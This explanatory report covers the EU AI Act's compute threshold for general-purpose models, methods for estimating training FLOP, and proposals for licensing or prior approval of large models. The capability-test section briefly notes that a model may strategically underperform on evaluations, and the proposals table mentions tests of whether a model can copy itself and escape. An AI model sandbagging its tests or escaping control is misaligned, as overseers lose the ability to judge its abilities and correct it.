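# Size thresholds and approval before release for very large AI models, and what the EU AI Act left out

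## What the AI Act regulates and how its text was negotiated

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024 after three years of negotiation. The Act covers AI products and, under separate rules, the large models that many of those products run on. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have pressed two proposals for the largest of these models. One is a size threshold, with extra duties for any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. The other is to require a public authority's approval before anyone releases such a model.

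The EU adopted a size threshold in a softened form. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the small arithmetic steps used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) carries "systemic risk", the Act's label for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models, but the company behind the model can contest this. The EU left prior approval out of the law. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a summary of the deal for the member states' ambassadors, does not list approval among the extra duties for these models, which are to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against intruders and report serious incidents.

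### Rules that follow the use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft had no size threshold because the Commission wanted to regulate how people use AI. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the draft, describes rules that get stricter as the risk of a use rises. The draft banned a few uses outright, including social scoring, in which authorities grade people by their behaviour. It allowed high-risk uses if the system met a list of requirements and passed a check before sale. Some other systems, such as those that converse with people, only had to make clear that they were machines. Most of the remaining systems had no new obligations.

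The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk AI, such as software that sorts CVs for employers, marks exams, or scores the credit of loan applicants. The Commission expected the high-risk class to include between 5% and 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the final deal.

The 2021 draft of the AI Act followed the pattern of EU product-safety law. For toys, machinery and medical devices, that law sets out what a safe product must achieve. The manufacturer must show before sale that its product achieves this, a step called conformity assessment, and a product that passes carries the CE mark. National authorities then police the market. Under the draft, the maker of a high-risk AI system likewise had to show before selling it that it met requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping,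 human oversight, accuracy and security.

When AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, the inspector examines the AI too. For most other high-risk systems, including the CV sorter, the draft let the maker do the assessment itself, enter the system in a public EU database and start selling. The exception was software that uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, which an outside body had to assess. The European Commission justified relying on self-assessment by saying that regulation was at an early stage and too few people were able to audit AI. More than half of those who gave a view on enforcement in its 2020 consultation, especially business associations, also favoured self-assessment beforehand combined with official enforcement afterwards.

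So even for uses that the Commission considered dangerous enough to regulate closely, makers could usually put a system on the market on the basis of their own declaration. Requiring an authority to approve a model before release would have been stricter than the same law's rules for software that decides who gets a job interview. The 2024 compromise, as summarised by the Council of the EU, does require permission for certain activities with particular systems. A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions, outside an official test scheme, needs approval from a market surveillance authority. Police need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to identify people from recorded footage, though they may obtain it up to 48 hours afterwards.

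This design depends on a term from product law, "intended purpose", which means the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program that ranks texts by relevance is high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking job applications, but close to unregulated if the provider sells the same code for ranking recipes.

### Models without a fixed use

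A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 has no single intended purpose. People use it for ranking job applications, for recipes, and for thousands of other things its maker never specified. The 2021 draft would have placed the duties on whichever company turned the model into a product for a use listed in the draft, and almost none on the model's maker. One of the draft's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) mentions makers of "pre-trained models" in a list of suppliers that also includes sellers of software tools and data. These suppliers were to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that carried duties.

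*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for one task such as sorting images, and assumed that the company building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. That is plausible when the supplied part does one thing, but much less so when a small recruitment firm builds on a giant model that somebody else trained. The firm did not choose the training data, usually cannot inspect the model and is unlikely to be able to fix a fault deep inside it.

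Better cooperation between companies would not remove risks that come from the model itself rather than from any one product. If a model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, that ability is present whether the model is used in a homework helper or an office assistant. A system that sorts uses by risk has no category for such a danger. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, compares these models to wholesale components in telecommunications, and describes the dispute that followed as one over whether the law should cover only the products on sale or the whole chain of production behind them.

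National governments had noticed the gap well before the public did. They negotiate in the Council of the EU, where they take turns holding the chair, called the Presidency, for six months. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Slovenian Presidency added an article in late 2021 that excluded what was then called general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone put it to a use the Act covered. In the first half of 2022, the French Presidency instead extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk uses.

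Under the Czech Presidency, the Council kept the French principle but postponed deciding how to apply it. According to the Council of the EU's press release on its position, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after a later legal measure had specified how, following a consultation and an impact assessment. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says the postponement avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. It also identifies a loophole that would let a model's maker escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

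The Council adopted that position on 6 December 2022. Only days earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, a chatbot running on one of its language models, and by January it had over 100 million users. The Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" only once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). In February 2023 generative AI, which produces text or images, was still not prominent in lawmakers' plans. By mid-April members of the European Parliament were rushing to rewrite the rules.

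Governments were already debating how to treat systems like ChatGPT before it came out. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* made this point, and the record of the three Presidencies supports it. Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, therefore overstated the effect a little in writing that the chatbot was sending rulemakers "back to the drawing board". ChatGPT did make the question more urgent, but the Council had just fixed its position. Parliament had been slower, so it could still respond, and in June 2023 it adopted a text that placed duties on the makers of these models whatever the use. The two institutions then had to negotiate from a Council text that was, in effect, written before ChatGPT and a Parliament text written after it.

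### The terms

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting letters, translating menus and writing spreadsheet formulas. Parliament added the term to the legislative text in 2023, and its committees agreed on their version that May. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, called the duties for providers of these models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

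In November 2023 the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model", which the final Act keeps. The two terms mean roughly the same thing. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. A typical example would be a language model that a bank uses for its customer chat and a publisher uses in a revision app. The Act distinguishes the model, such as GPT-4, from the system built on it, such as ChatGPT with its web page and chat window.

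The definition contains no number, and Genna expected its breadth to provoke objections and perhaps lawsuits. The Commission later supplied a rule of thumb in its guidelines of July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. This threshold is a hundredth of the one at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

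The provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4. A software firm that builds GPT-4 into its invoicing program is the provider of that program, but normally not of the model inside it. The rules apply whether or not the provider charges money. The European Commission also applies them to providers based outside the EU, which matters because most of the largest models come from there.

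Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. For example, an American company does this when it starts selling access to a new model over the internet and customers in the EU can sign up. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the term also covers downloads, cloud services and models built into apps. It includes some models that a company uses only internally, if they do work essential to a service it sells to others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

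Most of the Act's duties begin to apply at this moment. Before then, the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping. Prior approval would require an official decision before this moment or, in some versions, before training.

### Who decides

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the Parliament, whose members are directly elected by citizens, must then agree on the same text. Each first settles its own position. Their negotiators then meet in private with the Commission, in sessions called trilogues. The government holding the Council Presidency negotiates for the Council, within a mandate given by the member states' ambassadors. Spain held the Presidency in the second half of 2023.

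A deal in a trilogue is provisional until both institutions have voted for it. The Council does not need unanimity to pass such a law, but, as Genna notes, four countries may be enough to block it if they hold a large enough share of the EU's population.

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a history of the legislation. The count for Parliament's first vote comes from IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, and the exact days of the final votes come from European Sources Online.

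- 21 April 2021: the Commission adopts its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council unanimously adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The first trilogue takes place the same evening.
- 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023: the second, third and fourth trilogues settle some of the less disputed parts. The rules for general-purpose models stay open.
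- 29 November and 1 December 2023: the ambassadors give the Spanish Presidency a revised mandate.
- 6–8 December 2023: the fifth trilogue ends in a political agreement, which Parliament's history dates to 9 December.
- 2 February 2024: the ambassadors approve the text.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament passes the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives its final approval.
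- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal. It enters into force on 1 August.

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

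## How training compute is counted and why it became the measure of size

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to training compute, the total number of operations it takes to train a model. During training, a program feeds the model text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Each piece of text requires many multiplications and additions.

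### A count and a speed

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, or FLOP per second, which measures how fast a computer works. FLOP is like the distance a car has driven, and FLOPS is like its speed. Many writers add to the confusion by using "FLOPs", with a small s, as the plural of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

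An American executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, used both a count of operations and a speed. It set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set them for cloud companies hosting chip clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

Training compute also differs from the number of parameters, which is what people often mean by a model's size. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) gives the training compute of several unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. That took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model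 needed about 70% more compute because it was trained on eleven times as much text.

The amount of data can mislead in the same way, since running a lot of text through a tiny model takes little compute. The number of users has no fixed relation to training compute, since a company can spend a lot training a model that hardly anyone uses.

### Estimating compute from the model's design

For a standard language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

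C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research service, explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter for every token.

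OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

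6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold and matches the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama has little more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, but it took about 120 times the compute, mostly because Meta trained it on 52 times as much text.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate the words of a passage to one another, and these increase as passages get longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues also report a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, only about 6% higher than the formula's estimate.

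Using the wrong number of parameters causes a much bigger error. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large. It has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Meta's model, but only 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

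### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method requires no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

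Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^25 by this speed gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

These inputs are realistic. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 FLOP per second for the number format most commonly used in training, and typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. The run would take 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report for the largest training runs.

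The two methods rarely give exactly the same number. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it.

Each method also has a practical drawback for a regulator. The method based on the model's design and amount of training data relies on information that companies often treat as trade secrets. The hardware method reveals less, but it cannot distinguish between activities on the same chips, which is a problem if the law counts only some computations. Erben and colleagues propose that companies report both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. The European Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they document their assumptions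 and judge the result accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

### What belongs in the total

Someone still has to decide which computations to count. Developers train a large model in stages. In pre-training, which usually takes most of the compute, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it skills such as following instructions or solving problems step by step. They may also use other models to generate artificial training data, and they run unsuccessful experiments.

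One of the AI Act's recitals says that training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and the generation of artificial data. The European Commission's guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of a "parent" model, it can also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

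Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that measuring again after every adjustment would be a burden. This advice soon became outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who include Heim. They recommend counting by default all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, and admit that they probably would not have foreseen the shift toward post-training a year earlier.

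### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law could instead single out models by their number of parameters, number of users or test scores. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first measure, largely because a company can estimate it before training starts. Training that needs thousands of chips for months has to be planned in advance. An authority can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and reliable user numbers usually come after release.

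Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate. Data quality greatly affects how a model turns out, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Parameter counts are easy to obtain, but developers can remove parameters from a finished model without making it much less capable.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate. A company could stay below a limit on test scores by building a model that does badly on the test and well elsewhere. If it cuts training compute to stay below a compute limit, without improving its methods, it ends up with a weaker model.

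The threshold is also meant to exempt small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that price optimistic, and the estimate also implies high utilisation. At the same rent, the 29-day run described above would cost about $12.5 million. None of these figures includes staff or earlier experiments. A small company that adapts an existing model for its own product spends far less on compute, so a high threshold should not affect it. As computing gets cheaper, though, smaller developers will be able to reach any fixed threshold.

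The claim that outsiders can verify compute is weaker. As Ansari points out, regulators in the EU and elsewhere rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and none has an independent technical way of checking them. A cloud company can in principle see how many chips a customer rents and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities the power to demand such records.

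Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures, including compute, parameters, data, users, test results and estimates of risk. They gave compute only a "medium" score for correlation with risk, but a high one for ease of measurement and resistance to manipulation. Estimates of risk scored high for correlation with risk but low for ease of measurement. They call the ranking a first pass, and it rests on their own judgement, so it explains why they prefer compute but does little to prove that compute is the best measure.

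### A reason to look more closely

Because compute is such a rough guide to risk, Heim and Koessler want to limit its role. They would require a company whose model crosses the threshold to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. For example, a company might have to protect a model against theft as a precaution, but should be able to relax that protection if tests show that the model is harmless.

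Other laws already use simple numbers in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society. The authorities use the number of users to identify platforms where harm would affect many people, and the assessment is supposed to find out whether those platforms are harmful.

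Heim and Koessler therefore argue that stricter requirements need a better measure to trigger them. A crude measure can justify requiring a report or a round of tests, because a mistake does relatively little harm. Expensive or permanent restrictions need better evidence, except when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies. They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a small program for sorting job applications can be biased and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

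### Equal compute, unequal risk

The main objection to compute thresholds is that two models with the same training compute can pose very different dangers. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argues that such thresholds will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Better data, distillation and more efficient designs let developers get similar abilities from less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want a clear rule of some kind, because they think a test with several qualitative criteria would leave companies too uncertain about whether the law applies to them.

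Heim and Koessler concede much of this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The proxy depends mainly on two assumptions, that more compute makes a model more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. The evidence for these two assumptions is very uneven.

#### From compute to capability

The best evidence concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models showing that larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. Compute is less closely related to useful abilities. Erben and colleagues report that when results from many tasks are combined, compute correlates weakly with performance but still helps to predict it. It is an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task.

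*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the versions of Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 51.9%, 68.0% and 73.8% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. Meta trained all three on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The models trained with more compute scored higher, but the last sixfold increase added less than six percentage points.

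The pattern does not hold between companies. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models estimated to have passed 10^25 FLOP. In Meta's comparison, GPT-4 scored 64.5% on MATH, below the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was trained with less compute than the EU threshold. GPT-4 did better on a programming test, by 86.6% to 80.5%.

Meta had also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the compute of parent models, so a model below the threshold can gain abilities from one above it without the extra compute raising its own total.

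Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which specialised training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Small models like this one still seem less flexible than large ones when reasoning across different fields.

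Compute therefore predicts whether a model is broadly capable better than it predicts whether the model can do one particular thing. This is awkward for regulators, who worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. It matters less if they use the threshold only to choose which models to test for those abilities.

#### From capability to harm

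There are plausible arguments for the second link but much less data. A model that finds security flaws can help criminals attack a hospital or help the hospital repair its software first. The result depends on how many attackers there are, what they can do without the model, and how quickly the hospital acts. Heim and Koessler mention all these factors but don't give a way to convert a level of capability into an amount of risk. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood" and changes as society adapts.

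This gap weakens the case for measuring models by compute, but it also limits what critics can show. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several efficient designs, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. That is evidence that less compute can produce similar capability. But they do not document a case in which a model below the thresholds caused large-scale harm.

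They also warn that companies may stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, and so release models that make more mistakes. This is possible, but they give no example. A company competing to have the best model would lose a lot by stopping early, especially if the duties above the threshold are mostly testing and reporting.

Both kinds of error remain, but a law can limit the damage by allowing corrections. The AI Act lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The objection is much more serious if a law uses compute alone to decide that a company must adopt expensive safeguards or keep a model off the market.

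### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Thresholds can also be based on capability or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares both with compute thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safety measures, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. For example, a model might not be allowed to add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage.

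| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator or company needs to know | Chips, speed, utilisation and time, or parameters and tokens | What the model can do, including after post-training | How likely and how severe the harm is, given possible attackers and defences |
| When they can know it | As an estimate before training, more exactly afterwards | During and after training, including before release | In principle at any stage, but with great uncertainty |
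| Main weakness | Compute says little about specific dangers | Testers can miss abilities, and developers can manipulate tests | There is little past data, so estimates depend heavily on expert judgement |
| Most suitable use | Choosing which models to examine | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards | Deciding how much risk to accept, and helping to set capability thresholds |

Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year of operation. AI companies have no comparable record of accidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in far more ways than a reactor. Koessler and colleagues also point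 out that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

Capability tests are more practical, but Heim and Koessler list serious problems with them too. A model may fail a test of an ability it has, because small changes in the wording of a question can change its answers a lot. It may also underperform, either because its developer trained it to or because the model does so strategically.

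Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk, capability and compute thresholds. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level without further safeguards. Compute would help identify the models worth testing for those capabilities. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates as a guide.

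They reject using compute alone to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. In a system of prior approval, a compute threshold could therefore determine which companies have to apply, but the authority would need evidence about the model's capabilities and risks to decide whether to approve it.

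## How approval before release would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design for prior approval in the United States. A company would have to support its application with experiments showing that the model is safe. American regulators already approve new medicines and new types of aircraft in this way.

The term "licensing" covers more than approval before release. Under some licensing proposals, officials would examine each large model and could refuse it. Under others, a company would register with an agency, run a risk management programme and accept audits.

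### The parts of an approval system

A law has to define which models need approval. Most designs set a threshold for training compute, but lawmakers can also set one for capability. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review for models that reach a certain level on a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. Companies cannot look up the threshold, so the order lets them ask the government whether their model is above it.

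The applicant is normally the developer. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would also require licences for large data centres and for companies that build applications on a licensed model. ControlAI opposes building AI more intelligent than people.

The company adds to its application file as the project advances. In *Certified Safe*, it first submits a description of the model, a training timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop and evidence of its security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The company completes the file by adding the results of these experiments.

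The company, an outside tester or the government can run the experiments. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), two American bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations, while a third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license and oversee the verification organisations (Representative Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). This oversight matters because a tester paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient.

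The standard is the hardest part to write. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest sorting models by the results of a risk assessment:

- If severe risks are extremely unlikely, the company may release the model without extra restrictions.
- If the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves considerable doubt, the company limits who can obtain the model's weights (its trained parameters) and watches for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months.
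- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the company releases the model with safeguards, such as identity checks on users. Their example is an assistant that can help design vaccines but could also help design viruses that escape them.
- If the company cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it keeps the model off the market and considers deleting it.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under ordinary market supervision, a doubtful product stays on sale unless an authority shows that something is wrong with it. Prior approval keeps such a product off the market until the company shows that it meets the standard. This could decide many cases involving AI models, because the evidence is often unclear. The 12-month monitoring period is a compromise that allows a release despite some doubt.

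The law must also set a deadline for the authority's decision and specify what happens if the authority misses it. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's explicit approval.

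The AI Act treats silence as approval in one case. If a company asks to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions and the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may generally go ahead, unless national law rules out tacit approval. This protects companies from slow officials, but it also means an understaffed authority approves tests it has not examined.

Approval can come with conditions. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator issue a "deployment card" stating how the company may release the model and which safety measures it must maintain. The regulator also needs a way to withdraw permission if users discover a danger that the tests missed. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

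### Approving a training run, a release or a developer

The authority can examine a finished model before release, so this is the easiest stage to judge what the model can do. But some harm may come earlier. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before release, and that a company may already be using it internally or testing it with outside workers.

Approval before training deals with those risks, but the authority then has no model to test and can only examine plans, such as how the company will protect the model against theft and what it will do if dangerous abilities appear. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

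An authority can also license the developer, as regulators do with banks. It examines the company's staff, security and procedures, and the company may then train or release several models under one licence. This saves work when companies update their models every few weeks, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

A bill in the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require approval of both AI developers and their work. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new department would issue credentials to companies working on "advanced" AI. The department would define "advanced" itself, adjust the definition as technology progresses and have full access to the companies' data centres.

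Updates are a problem for any system that approves individual releases, because a developer may change a model after a few weeks, while a medicine keeps the same formula for years. ControlAI would automatically approve applications that do not significantly increase a licensed model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a short risk assessment before each large update and at regular intervals, such as every three months.

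### Four degrees of strictness

EU law already has examples of lighter and heavier checks before sale. From the lightest to the strictest, they are:

1. **Notification.** The company informs the authorities and may then sell. Before selling a new cosmetic in the EU, a company must enter it in a central database, but it does not have to wait for an answer.
2. **Self-declared conformity.** The company assesses its own product, as the makers of most toys do and as the AI Act allows for most high-risk systems.
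3. **Assessment by an outside body.** An independent organisation, which the state designates but the manufacturer usually pays, has to issue a certificate. Pacemakers need one.
4. **Authorisation by an authority.** The company may not sell until a public authority says yes. For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the European Commission makes the decision. The assessment can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

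Only authorisation is full prior approval, although a required certificate from an outside body can also keep a product off the market. Notification is stricter when it includes a waiting period. The American order of June 2026 creates a similar but voluntary arrangement, in which the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

### The proposals

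The idea of licensing large models reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He called for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence, as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

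Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July 2023. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. In December, *Safe before sale*, a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, applied the FDA's methods to foundation models. ControlAI's later scheme builds on promises that governments and companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

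| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | Capabilities above a level still to be set | A new US agency | That it meets safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape; independent audits |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Activities with a potential for large-scale harm, if other rules are inadequate | Left open | That it meets safety standards on risk assessment, outside scrutiny, safeguards and monitoring |
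| Blumenthal and Hawley | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | An independent oversight body | Programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Foundation models, treated like the riskiest medical devices | A regulator with powers like the FDA's | Evidence of safety, which the regulator examines directly |
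| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP; data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second; applications built on licensed models | National AI safety institutes, turned into regulators | Plans for reducing risks and shutting systems down; for data centres, chip tracking and identity checks on customers |

The proposals differ greatly in strictness. The senators' framework would require companies to "register" and meet conditions for a licence, but most of those conditions concern the company's procedures. A developer could have a good testing programme and still get a bad result, and the framework's licensing paragraph does not set a pass mark. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is stricter because the regulator would judge the evidence about the product.

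ControlAI gives the most exact triggers, but its threshold for data centres, 10^17 FLOP per second, is very low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it at peak speed, and even at that speed they would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The rule would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a licensable model on their own, which makes sense only if the authority worries about companies splitting a training run among several sites.

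ControlAI's bans are much less exact. One would prohibit systems that "surpass human intelligence in general tasks", and another would prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban could cover a model that writes code for training its successor.

Anderljung and colleagues gave conditional support. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to the risk, and wanted governments to develop standards, tests and expertise first. The paper has more than twenty authors from companies, universities and research institutes, so they have no single position in 2026 to compare with it. Anderljung's later work with Koessler and colleagues focuses on the standard itself and describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

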